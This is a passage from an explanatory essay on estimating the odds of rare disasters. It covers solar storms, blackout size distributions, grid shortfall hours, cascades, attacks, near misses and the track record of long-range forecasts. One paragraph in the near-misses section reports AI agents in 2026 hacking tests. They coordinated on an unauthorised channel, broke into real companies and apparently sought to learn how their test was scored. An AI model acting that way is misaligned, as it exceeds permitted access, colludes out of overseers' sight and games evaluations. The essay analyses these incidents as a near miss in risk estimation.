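The shape of the tail accounts for much of the spread in the estimates. Roodman found that an exponential tail fits the storms since 1957 better than a power law does, as did Moriña and colleagues. *Solar extreme events* (2015), a review, reports that traces of ancient bursts of solar particles suggest the largest bursts are rarer than a flat power law predicts. This is weaker evidence about magnetic storms, because their strength doesn't always match that of the particle bursts, and the review doesn't offer a better estimate than 12%.

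Researchers also disagree about how strong the 1859 storm was. *Extreme solar events* (Cliver et al., 2022) lists estimates from 625 to 1,760 nT. The range is wide because instruments were scarce at the time and strong storms often drove them off the scale. The probability of "another Carrington event" therefore depends on the strength assumed for the 1859 storm. If it was 1,760 nT, the chance of a repeat within a decade falls from 0.92% to 0.0005% in the model of Moriña and colleagues, a factor of more than 1,000, but only from 12% to 1.5% in Riley's.

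The estimate also depends on which years are counted. The Dst index starts in 1957, and no storm since then has come close to 850 nT. For earlier storms, Cliver et al. cite reconstructions from old magnetic readings and sightings of auroras: about 949 nT for 1859, 1,000 nT for 1872 and 907 nT for 1921. Three such storms between 1859 and 2026 would imply a chance of about 16% per decade. That is probably too high, because the 1859 storm is the reason the count starts in that year. Without it, the chance is about 11%, close to Riley's figure. But the estimate for 1921 has a margin of error of 132 nT, so that storm may have been below 850 nT, and the estimate for 1872 is even rougher.

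Only one event counts toward an estimate that uses 1,760 nT as the threshold. From that event, Love's *Uncertainties in estimates of the occurrence rate of rare space weather events* estimates a probability of 6.3% per decade, with a 95% interval from under 0.1% to 23%. Longer records can improve estimates for slightly weaker storms. Using data back to the early 1900s, *Extreme-event magnetic storm probabilities derived from rank statistics of historical Dst intensities* (Love, 2021) estimates a 24.6% probability per solar cycle (about 11 years) of a storm stronger than that of March 1989. Phillips reports in *The chance of storms just doubled* that powerful storms are roughly twice as likely as studies of the period since the 1950s had suggested.

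A fit can even imply that storms above a certain strength are impossible. *A limit for the values of the Dst geomagnetic index* (2024) fits a generalised Pareto distribution to data from 1957–2014 and finds a maximum of about 851 nT, with wide uncertainty. If the reconstructions of earlier storms are right, up to three storms had already exceeded that limit before 1957. Estimates based on physical arguments give a much higher maximum of roughly 2,000–2,500 nT.

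The published intervals don't show which estimate is right. The interval from Moriña and colleagues excludes all the estimates above theirs in the table, but it measures only the uncertainty that remains if their model is right. Roodman tested several methods on millions of artificial data sets and found that the "95%" intervals from most of them contained the true value only 85–90% of the time. The method that did best gave him the widest interval, 0–11.6%, which nearly reaches Riley's 12%.

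A planner can average the two estimates, weighting each by how likely she thinks it is to be right. If she gives the power law's 10.3% a weight of 25% and Roodman's 0.70% a weight of 75%, the result is 3.1% per decade. Most of that comes from the power law, even though she thinks it is probably wrong.

The chance of a long blackout also depends on how a storm would affect the grid. In *Mapping a Carrington storm*, Love, Lucas and colleagues (2025) estimate that a Carrington storm would produce electric fields in the ground about 55% stronger than in 1989. Within Virginia alone, the strength would range from 0.05 to 30.3 volts per kilometre, so the effect on the grid depends heavily on where the lines and transformers are. Roodman considers it an open question how much a storm twice as intense as the one in 1989 would damage modern society.

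The return period of even a past storm depends on what the analyst measures. Elvidge and Themens found in *The Probability of the May 2024 Geomagnetic Superstorm* that the storm was a 1-in-12.5-year event by magnitude but a 1-in-41-year event by duration.

### How large blackouts get

Blackouts are much more common than extreme solar storms, so there is more to fit. Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016), in *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk*, analysed 22 years of records from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the grid. For the western grid, they found that

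P(power lost > x) is proportional to 1/x^0.98

A blackout ten times as large is therefore about a tenth as frequent. If costs rose in proportion to size, blackouts of 1,000–10,000 megawatts (MW) would do about as much damage in the long run as those of 100–1,000 MW. Carreras and colleagues expect costs to rise at least that fast, and estimate that western blackouts above 1,000 MW pose a greater total risk than medium-sized ones. They also advise against using the average size of a blackout, because a single large event can change it a lot.

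Other countries' records also have fat tails. *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (Hartmann, Deng and colleagues, 2023) reports exponents of about 1.3 to 2.0 from earlier studies. These describe the probability density, so subtracting one converts them to the same form as the western grid's 0.98, giving 0.3 to 1.0. At 0.3, a blackout 100 times as large is four times rarer, while at 1.0 it is 100 times rarer. The studies measure size differently, such as by energy, power or customers, so differences between the grids don't explain all of this variation.

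The fits also use fewer events than the length of the records suggests. *Analysis of major failures in Europe's power grid* (2009) fits the power law to only 104 events, about 15% of the total, when size is measured by undelivered energy, and to 57 when it is measured by lost power. The remaining events are too small to follow the power law.

Hines, Apt and Talukdar (2009), in *Large blackouts in North America*, found strong support for a power law and no decline in the frequency of large US blackouts between 1984 and 2006. Hines and his colleagues also estimated that a 100-year blackout, one with a 1% chance of being equalled or exceeded each year, would be three times as large as the 2003 blackout in the American Northeast. The 2003 blackout cut off 61,800 MW, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Blackout Threat Unmitigated a Decade After the Northeast Went Dark*, so a 100-year blackout would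 cut off about 185,000 MW. There is a 14% chance of a blackout at least that large over fifteen years.

No blackout of that size has happened in North America, so the estimate assumes the curve continues beyond the recorded blackouts. Carreras and colleagues point out that none of the continent's main grids has ever failed completely or almost completely. The records can't show whether such a failure is rare or practically impossible.

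An accepted explanation for the power law would help forecasters decide how far to extend it. One theory is that operators and customers keep pushing a grid close to its limits, where a small fault can cause a blackout of almost any size. Another is that engineers protect the grid well against the faults they expect, which leaves it vulnerable to others. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) suggests a third theory, that the number of customers affected by US blackouts follows a power law because city sizes do. The exponents are nearly the same, 1.31 for blackouts and 1.37 for cities. If city size is the main cause, the tail may end at the size of the largest urban areas, but if grids run close to their limits, it could extend to the whole grid. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet fully explained these power laws.

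### Expected hours of shortfall

Grid planners also have to consider whether demand will gradually outgrow supply. They simulate a future year hour by hour, many times over, using demand and weather from past years and letting power plants break down at random. They then count the hours when the available plants can't meet demand. The average number of these hours per simulated year is called loss-of-load hours.

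A small hypothetical grid has three 100 MW plants, each out of service 5% of the time. Demand is 250 MW for 100 hours a year and 200 MW for the other 8,660. In the peak hours, there is a shortfall if at least one plant is out, which has a chance of 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%. In the other hours, at least two plants have to be out, which has a chance of 0.725%. The expected shortfall is 0.143 × 100 + 0.00725 × 8,660, or about 77 hours a year.

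Now a data centre adds a constant 60 MW. Demand exceeds the capacity of all three plants in the 100 peak hours, and one breakdown causes a shortfall in any of the remaining hours. The total rises to about 1,335 hours of shortfall, seventeen times the earlier figure, although demand has grown by less than a third.

A similar effect explains the most alarming official projection for the American grid. The US Department of Energy's *Evaluating the Reliability and Security of the United States Electric Grid* (July 2025) projected that annual hours of shortfall could rise from about 8 to more than 800 by 2030. American planners have traditionally aimed for no more than one day of shortfall in ten years, which the department translated into 2.4 hours a year.

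The department assumed that data centres would add 50 gigawatts (GW) of demand by 2030 and that 104 GW of coal, gas and other dependable plants would close. It counted 209 GW of new capacity, of which only 22 GW could run regardless of the weather. Even if none of those plants closed, it still projected a shortfall for about 270 hours a year.

Critics, including clean-energy groups, objected that the department treated announced closures as certain but counted only new plants already at an advanced stage. Few projects that could open in 2029 or 2030 had reached that stage by 2025. The main case also leaves out the most likely responses to a growing shortage. Owners would delay closures, companies would build plants faster, and regulators could refuse to connect a data centre until there was enough power. The 800-hour figure is reasonable as a warning of what could happen if nobody responded,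 but it is a poor forecast for 2030.

The demand figure is also a forecast, and it may count some data centres more than once because developers often ask several utilities for a connection before building one. Later official assessments have nevertheless raised the forecast. In its 2025 *Long-Term Reliability Assessment*, NERC expected summer peak demand to grow by more than 200 GW over ten years, mainly because of data centres. A year earlier, it had expected about 130 GW. Near the limit of supply, the hours of shortfall rise much faster than demand, so an uncertainty of 70 GW in demand makes the estimated hours of shortfall even more uncertain.

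### Shared software

All of these methods assume that the future will resemble the past in some relevant way. But a record that looks harmless does not rule out a much larger failure. In the IT outage of July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices by Microsoft's estimate, including many at airlines, banks and hospitals.

Suppose that 1,000 companies each have a serious IT failure on one day in 1,000, independently of one another. On a typical day about one company is down, and the chance that 100 are down at once is practically zero. Now suppose that all the companies use the same security program, and that once in 20 years its supplier sends out an update that crashes every computer. Each company's failure rate barely changes, from one day in 1,000 to about one in 880, but all 1,000 companies now fail together once in 20 years.

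The shared program, like the flood in the hospital's basement, is a common cause that separate failure records don't reveal. An analyst would have to find out which software the companies share, because a curve fitted to the sizes of past failures wouldn't show it.

### Cascades

In a cascade, each failure makes others more likely. If each failure causes k further failures on average, and k is below 1, one initial failure leads to an average total of 1/(1 − k) failures, including the first. The total is 2 if k is 0.5, 10 if k is 0.9 and 50 if k is 0.98. When k is close to 1, the sizes of cascades begin to follow a power law. A small change in how a grid operates can change k enough to make records from previous decades misleading, even if the grid's parts break down no more often than before.

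The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was a cascade of rising voltage. Generators disconnect automatically when the voltage gets too high, to prevent damage. Some of them had been holding the voltage down, so when they disconnected, it rose further and more generators disconnected. According to the European grid operators' investigation, this was the first blackout of its kind in Europe.

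An analyst who had estimated the risk by listing the causes of earlier European blackouts would have missed this one. A curve fitted to blackout sizes allows for a large failure from an unfamiliar cause, but engineers can't use it to identify what to fix.

Operators also change the grid after a failure, which may raise or lower the probability of another. Carreras and colleagues note that some measures that prevent small blackouts can eventually make large ones more likely.

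### Attackers who adapt

Attackers, unlike solar storms, can target the transformer whose loss would do the most damage. The past rate of attacks depended on attackers' goals, skills and fear of retaliation at the time, all of which can change within months. If defenders protect the weakest substation, a competent attacker will try the second weakest. So a decade without a successful attack on a grid is weaker evidence about future attacks than a decade without an accidental failure is about future accidents.

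Insurers therefore often describe a specific attack and estimate its cost. *Business Blackout* (2015), by the insurance market Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, describes a hypothetical attack in which malicious software damages 50 generators in the northeastern United States and leaves 93 million people without power. It estimates that the attack would cost the US economy $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most severe version, and that insurers would pay between $21 billion and $71 billion.

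Lloyd's considered the attack improbable but technically possible, and placed it within the one-in-200-year range that insurers must be able to survive. If that is read as an annual probability of 0.5%, the probability over the fifteen years 2026–2040 would be about 7%. But the 0.5% corresponds to a standard regulators use to set insurers' capital requirements, and nobody derived it by counting attacks. The scenario is therefore much better evidence of an attack's potential cost than of its probability.

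### Near misses

Close calls can add to a short record. If disasters and near misses begin in the same way, then

rate of disasters = rate of close calls × P(disaster, given a close call)

Analysts can count close calls, but it is harder to estimate the chance that one becomes a disaster. After five close calls without a disaster, the chance that the next one ends in disaster could still be as high as 45%. After 100, the upper limit is about 3%, by the same reasoning as for a record of years without a disaster.

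For solar storms, physics helps estimate the second factor. In July 2012, a powerful solar eruption missed the Earth. The direction of an eruption doesn't depend on where the Earth is, so scientists can estimate what share of such eruptions would hit. Love has proposed counting the eruptions that miss as well, which would give a larger sample than the storms on Earth alone.

The severity of a near miss still has to be estimated with a model. An early calculation, which assumed the most damaging conditions, found that the 2012 eruption could have caused a storm of 1,182 nT, stronger than most estimates for the 1859 storm. *Interplanetary electric fields for extreme magnetic storms* (Love, Rigler and colleagues, 2026) gives a median estimate of 495 nT, weaker than the 1989 storm, with a range of 378–648 nT. It also finds that a Carrington-class storm requires a weaker electric field in the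 solar wind than several earlier estimates suggested. The 2012 eruption was therefore probably less dangerous than people thought, but the conditions for an extreme storm may be more common.

AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, caused another kind of near miss in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 joined the attack. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations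 during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

These intrusions show that AI agents can get out of a test and into a real company's systems without anyone intending it. If an event tree gave this step a 20% chance, the figure should now be close to 100%, which would make the final disaster about five times as likely if the other steps stayed the same. But the later steps may be much harder. Breaking into a software company doesn't show that an agent could enter a grid's control systems, stay there unnoticed and shut down enough equipment to cause a national blackout.

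The AI incidents also have no equivalent of the eruption's random direction. Nobody knows what share of such intrusions would lead to large-scale harm, and the share may change with every new model. The 700 agents acted together in one incident, so an analyst can't count them as 700 independent trials. Tests of hacking skill encourage behaviour that is rarer in ordinary work. AI companies could make the incidents more useful for estimating rates by publishing how many comparable tests they ran, how closely they monitored them, and how often the agents stayed where they were supposed to.

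## How well such forecasts have turned out

Suppose forecasters give each of many different disasters a 1% chance, and none of them happens. If the forecasts are right and the disasters are independent, the chance of n quiet outcomes in a row is 0.99^n. Statisticians usually reject a hypothesis if it gives the observed result a chance below 5%. To reject the 1%, they therefore need

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

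or 299 forecasts, none of which comes true. This is the reasoning behind the 3/n limit, applied to events instead of years. The number needed depends heavily on the forecast:

| Probability given to each event | Independent forecasts needed to reject it if nothing happens |
|---|---|
| 21.5% | 13 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Even 299 forecasts may not be enough to show that a 1% estimate is too high. If the true chance is 0.5%, there is a 78% chance that at least one of the disasters happens, and a single disaster would make the record compatible with 1%. Estimates that are far too low are easier to detect. If forecasters give 35 independent events a 1% chance each and two of them happen, that is enough to reject the 1% estimate.

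Forecasts of AI catastrophe are fairly few, and they are not independent. The 272 experts in the Delphi study made thousands of estimates, but for only 24 risks over one five-year period, so there will be at most 24 outcomes to compare them with. The headline figures, including the 21.5%, also assume no new safeguards. If companies and governments add some, it will be impossible to check whether those figures were right.

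Even a large set of forecasts can be almost useless for judging accuracy if the outcomes depend on one another. For example, 300 forecasts of different AI disasters might all depend on whether advanced AI turns out to be hard to control. If there is a 10% chance that it does, and each disaster then has a 10% chance of happening but otherwise cannot happen, a forecast of 1% is exactly right for every disaster. Yet there is a 90% chance that none of the 300 happens. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, notes that one large shock can also upset ordinary long-range predictions on many topics, and it expects that the Covid-19 pandemic did this to many predictions made in 2015.

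Researchers therefore have to test these forecasts indirectly, by checking the same forecasters on easier questions, looking up old long-range forecasts about other subjects, or comparing engineers' estimates with later accidents.

### The first 38 answers from the XPT

The XPT, the 2022 tournament between specialists and superforecasters, had 172 questions, of which 38 had an answer by mid-2025. They covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and specialists working within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public scored far worse, at about the level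 of a participant at the 3rd percentile.

Individual participants were nevertheless no more accurate than two simple rules, one that always forecasts no change and one that extends the current trend. Both rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The "no change" rule is no help in preparing for a disaster, just like the imaginary forecaster who gave every power failure a 0% chance.

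Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the "no change" rule, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation.

Both groups were much too cautious about AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to what AI systems then achieved:

| Achievement | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
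| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The specialists were closer on all four. Any one of these results favours their view of AI progress by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the probabilities for all four would give about 65 to 1, but that assumes the results were independent, and they all depended on the same rapid improvement in language models. The range for a single result is therefore a safer reading of the evidence.

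Participants overestimated progress on climate technology, whereas they had underestimated it on AI. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median specialist expected $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the specialists 0.60 million. The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both areas, so their forecasts were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

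Short-range accuracy in the XPT has not so far shown whose long-range estimates to trust, although the organisers had hoped it would. The correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. This weakens the case for using the superforecasters' record to favour their low estimates, but it doesn't support the high estimates. A modest correlation could also have gone undetected, because there were only 38 questions, few of them about AI. The next large group of questions will resolve in 2030. In one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and specialists 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists.

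### Forecasting AI progress

Other forecasters had underestimated AI before the XPT participants did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes contests that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which experts and superforecasters predicted benchmark scores. Actual scores on tests such as MATH were at the far upper end of what they had thought possible. By the second year, machine learning researchers were better calibrated, but superforecasters still guessed too low.

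A later group did much better on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025 with the outcomes:

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
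| Cybench, hacking puzzles | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The survey's respondents were unusually worried about AI. Three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every task better than people would have extremely bad consequences, such as extinction. They forecast benchmark results well, but this doesn't show that worried people forecast better, because the survey had no comparison group of sceptics. Respondents who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later. The forecasts also covered only about a year, and some respondents answered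 after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which had already raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%.

Among the benchmarks, forecasters were furthest off on Cybench, one of the two tests that the cyber risk models in an earlier section use to measure AI's ability. Some respondents had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. Forecasters were less accurate about events outside the laboratory, where they had less data to extrapolate. They underestimated revenue by nearly half and expected about three times as much public concern as there was. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high", which it did.

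Forecasts in the newer LEAP surveys have also been too low. At the end of 2025, the median expert expected the best score in 2026 on the hardest problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14%. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the score the median expert had forecast for the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

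This miss is less dramatic than it looks. One reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% means five correct answers. Before that, the top four models had each solved one problem, and three different problems between them. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would get at least five out of 15 right about 5% of the time. The question was also about the best score by any model on any set during the year, which gives many chances for a lucky result.

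In spring 2026, LEAP asked forecasters how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability at the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours, as measured by METR, which runs this test. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. The record had passed the public's forecast and nearly reached the other two, with more than seven months of the year left. Nobody can score the forecasts until the year ends, but they leave little room for further progress.

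Superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts on at least one question. In the same survey, their median date for an AI that can complete eight-hour tasks with 80% reliability was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts. Forecasters can learn from their mistakes about AI, at least when they find out the outcomes every few months.

AI systems also became good forecasters sooner than expected. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a July 2026 analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that they already matched superforecasters, months earlier than the institute had projected. In September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. The questions in that contest resolve within months.

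### From capability to harm

If a certain kind of disaster requires a certain AI capability, its probability by a given date is

P(disaster) = P(capability arrives in time) × P(disaster, given the capability)

Someone who has underestimated AI progress should raise the first factor, the probability that advanced AI arrives. How much this changes the overall estimate depends on how low that probability was. When the XPT superforecasters assumed that advanced AI would arrive by 2070, their median for extinction rose only about fourfold and stayed well below the AI specialists' median, a disagreement that benchmark scores can't settle.

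Faster progress can also affect the second factor, because having less time to develop safeguards makes a disaster more likely. But if AI reaches a level that some people considered extremely dangerous and no disaster follows, those people should lower their estimate of the danger at that level. A year or two without a disaster is only weak evidence, though, especially for someone who had put the annual risk at a few per cent.

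The forecasting record on AI therefore gives reason to doubt low catastrophe estimates that depend on AI remaining weak until 2035 or 2040. It gives much less reason to change estimates that already assume rapid progress and are low because the forecaster expects people to keep control of AI.

### Forecasts made decades ago

Most old long-range forecasts are hard to score. Luke Muehlhauser's 2019 review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, concludes that it is difficult to learn much from them. He also commissioned a new study, which aimed to check at least 400 forecasts with horizons of ten years or more.

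Some of the forecasts were precise enough to check. One from 1972 put the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000, and the actual figure was about 370. One from 1980 put the world population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and it was about 6.1 billion. But one from 1964 predicted "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 without specifying how accurate they had to be.

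Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. Muehlhauser also found few useful comparisons between the forecasts and the predictions of a simple rule, so a good record might only mean that the questions were easy. As far as he could tell, the people who produced the best-known long-range studies never checked how their forecasts turned out.

Forecasters in the XPT and LEAP avoid some of these problems by giving probabilities for carefully defined events. Those forecasts will be much more useful to researchers in 2050 than most forecasts from the 1960s are now, but they can't help anyone choose between today's estimates.

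The best direct evidence comes from questions that the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked in 1988 and 1997 and scored in 2022. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. In 1988, 13 people estimated the chances that various countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people answered similar questions and also estimated the chances of border changes and secessions.

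| | New nuclear powers | Border changes and secessions |
|---|---|---|
| Changes within 25 years | 5 out of 42 questions | 9 out of 40 questions |
| Experts' average Brier score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Other forecasters' average Brier score | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Typical error | Estimates too high | Estimates too low |

Experts on nuclear weapons clearly did better than non-experts. They also beat a rule that gave every country the true base rate for the period, which nobody could have known in advance. Experts on borders did no better than non-experts, though both groups beat the base rate. Accuracy fell with time on both subjects, but about two and a half times as fast for borders.

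The nuclear results come from 126 combinations of country, survey and horizon. Ten of these ended in a new nuclear power, but those ten reflect only three events, because the same test can count at several horizons and in both surveys. India tested weapons in 1998, Pakistan responded with its own tests that year, and North Korea followed in 2006. Tetlock and colleagues calculate a chance of less than 1 in 1,000 that the experts' advantage was luck, but they treat the 126 combinations as separate evidence. The results show only that a small group of experts was more worried about the three countries that went on to test weapons.

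This is still a success at a range of 25 years, and it shows that long-range forecasting can sometimes work. Tetlock and colleagues chose these subjects because they change slowly and have known warning signs. A country usually needs years to build a nuclear bomb, and Pakistan's and North Korea's programmes were already causing concern. An AI catastrophe that developed gradually, such as a slow loss of democratic control, might give experts similar warning signs, but a sudden one might not.

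Tetlock and colleagues also checked how the scores would change if history had gone differently. The experts' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. A single sudden catastrophe could therefore have overturned the finding that expertise helps, without any change in the forecasts.

The study also does not test how well people estimate very small probabilities. Forecasters had to choose from 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, and were told to round anything below 5% down to zero. As a result, 65% of the answers were zero. The scale gave forecasters no way to distinguish a risk of 3% from one of 0.01%, which is the kind of difference that separates the two sides of the argument over AI.

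### Accuracy by horizon

Public forecasting platforms have much larger samples but shorter horizons. Rethink Priorities analysed 47,548 predictions from PredictionBook, a website where hobbyists record forecasts. Only 1,369 (about 3%) were for more than five years ahead. Surprisingly, these had a better average Brier score (0.140) than predictions for less than a year ahead (0.162). Rethink Priorities also analysed Metaculus's combined forecasts on 798 questions. Their Brier scores got slightly worse as the horizon lengthened, from 0.151 for the shortest to 0.169 for the longest.

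The PredictionBook result probably arose because the long-range questions were easier. A forecast that a stable country will still exist in ten years is safer than a forecast of tomorrow's share prices. niplav's *Range and Forecasting Accuracy* removed such differences in difficulty by comparing forecasts on the same question, and found that those made closer to the date the question was resolved were generally more accurate. How far ahead people can forecast before they do no better than guessing remains unknown. niplav's estimates range from less than a day to about 10²¹ years, depending on the method.

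Superforecasters' reputation also comes mostly from short-range forecasts. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters did 60 days ahead.

Rethink Priorities found that events on both platforms happened less often than people predicted, and that the gap was larger for forecasts further ahead. This error might matter for forecasts of catastrophes. Rethink Priorities suggests that people hesitate to give a very low probability to something that sounds plausible and has years to happen. According to a correction fitted to the PredictionBook data, a 30% forecast for more than five years ahead should have been about 15%.

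Applying this correction to AI catastrophes would be a mistake. It turns a 10% forecast into −2%, so it doesn't work for unlikely events. The direction of the error also varies by subject, since Tetlock's forecasters gave border changes too low a probability and the XPT participants did the same for AI progress. But the underlying warning, that a scenario can sound plausible and still be very unlikely, is relevant to surveys that ask whether AI will cause some vividly described disaster.

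Economists get better long-range results by forecasting a range. If the ranges are well calibrated, about 90% of countries' actual incomes will fall inside their 90% intervals. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Lunsford and West, 2026) tested six models on ten economic variables from many countries, at horizons of 10 and 25 years. Some of the simplest models were reasonably well calibrated. For variables that tend to return to a stable average, a model that moves gradually back towards that average worked well. For variables with no such average, the best choices included a random walk, in which each year's change is independent of the last.

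In a random walk, uncertainty grows with the square root of time. If the typical yearly change is 3%, the 90% range after T years is roughly ±1.645 × 3% × √T, or about ±16% after 10 years and ±25% after 25. Such a model can be calibrated without being very informative, because its range is wide and it doesn't predict what causes the changes.

Planners could use the same approach for slow-moving parts of infrastructure risk, such as electricity demand. It is much less useful for catastrophes, which lie far outside the 90% range. A century of data contains only four separate 25-year periods, and countries often suffer wars and depressions at the same time. A model can therefore forecast the middle 90% of outcomes well without anyone knowing whether its estimate for the worst 0.1% is right.

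### Nuclear reactors

Engineers have occasionally published a probability for a rare disaster and later had enough operating experience to check it. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). The world's nuclear power plants have now run for a total of roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so the estimate implies about one meltdown.

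There have been more, but how many more depends on what counts. Three accidents are on nearly every list: Three Mile Island in the United States (1979), Chernobyl in the Soviet Union (1986) and Fukushima Daiichi in Japan (2011). At Fukushima, three cores melted. The last column below shows how likely at least that many events would be if the 1975 estimate were right and the events were independent:

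| What counts | Events | Reactor-years | Observed rate | Chance if the estimate is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core meltdowns in the United States | 1 | about 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 22% |
| Accidents worldwide | 3 | about 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 | 8% |
| Melted cores worldwide | 5 | about 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 0.4% |

Counting cores makes the estimate easy to reject, but counting accidents leaves it just short of rejection at the 5% level. Accidents are the better unit for this test because one tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima. Cores are the better unit for predicting how many reactors will be destroyed.

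Defenders can also object to counting Chernobyl, since the study examined American reactors and the Soviet design was very different. Critics can add older partial meltdowns, such as those at Fermi 1 in Michigan (1966) and Saint-Laurent in France (1969 and 1980), which would raise the total to at least eight cores. With three accidents, the 95% interval for the true rate is about 1 in 2,300 to 1 in 32,000, so the record alone can't settle the dispute.

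The study's ranges were probably less reliable than its central estimate. In 1978, a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis couldn't determine whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but concluded that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979, about two months before the accident at Three Mile Island. But the study had correctly identified small leaks and human mistakes as major sources of risk, and both played a part in that accident.

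Later estimates could be too high. In 1982, Joseph Minarick and Carl Kukielka used near misses from 1969 to 1979 to estimate that an American reactor would suffer severe core damage once in about 220 to 590 reactor-years. At those rates, about 8 to 20 such accidents should have occurred in the roughly 4,500 American reactor-years since then, but there have been none. Operators improved their reactors and training after Three Mile Island, so the estimate may have been more accurate when it was made.

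Estimates from detailed engineering models were within about a factor of five of the observed rate of meltdowns. This is a good result for such a rare event, and it supports using these models for power grids and other systems with well-understood parts, but not for AI.

### The Space Shuttle

NASA's official estimates for the Space Shuttle were much worse. After the shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman joined the official inquiry and asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the vehicle. In *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986), he reported estimates from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher probabilities came from working engineers and the lowest from management.

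Two of the Shuttle's 135 flights ended in the loss of the orbiter, the second when Columbia broke up during its return in 2003. That is one loss in about 68 flights. The chance of at least two losses would have been about one in a million if the managers' figure had been right, and 39% if the engineers' figure had been right.

This comparison is slightly unfair to the managers, because the engineers gave Feynman their estimates after the Challenger accident and may have been influenced by it. A fairer test uses only the 110 flights that followed, which included one loss. The engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 still fits that record much better, since it gives a 67% chance of at least one loss in 110 flights, while the managers' 1 in 100,000 gives 0.1%.

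At least one good estimate predated the accident. A range safety officer, whose job included planning for rockets that go off course, had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rocket flights had failed, or about 1 in 25. He thought that careful selection and inspection of parts might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably not achievable. The Shuttle used two such boosters on every flight, and one out of 270 failed. His estimate was somewhat pessimistic, but far closer than the official one.

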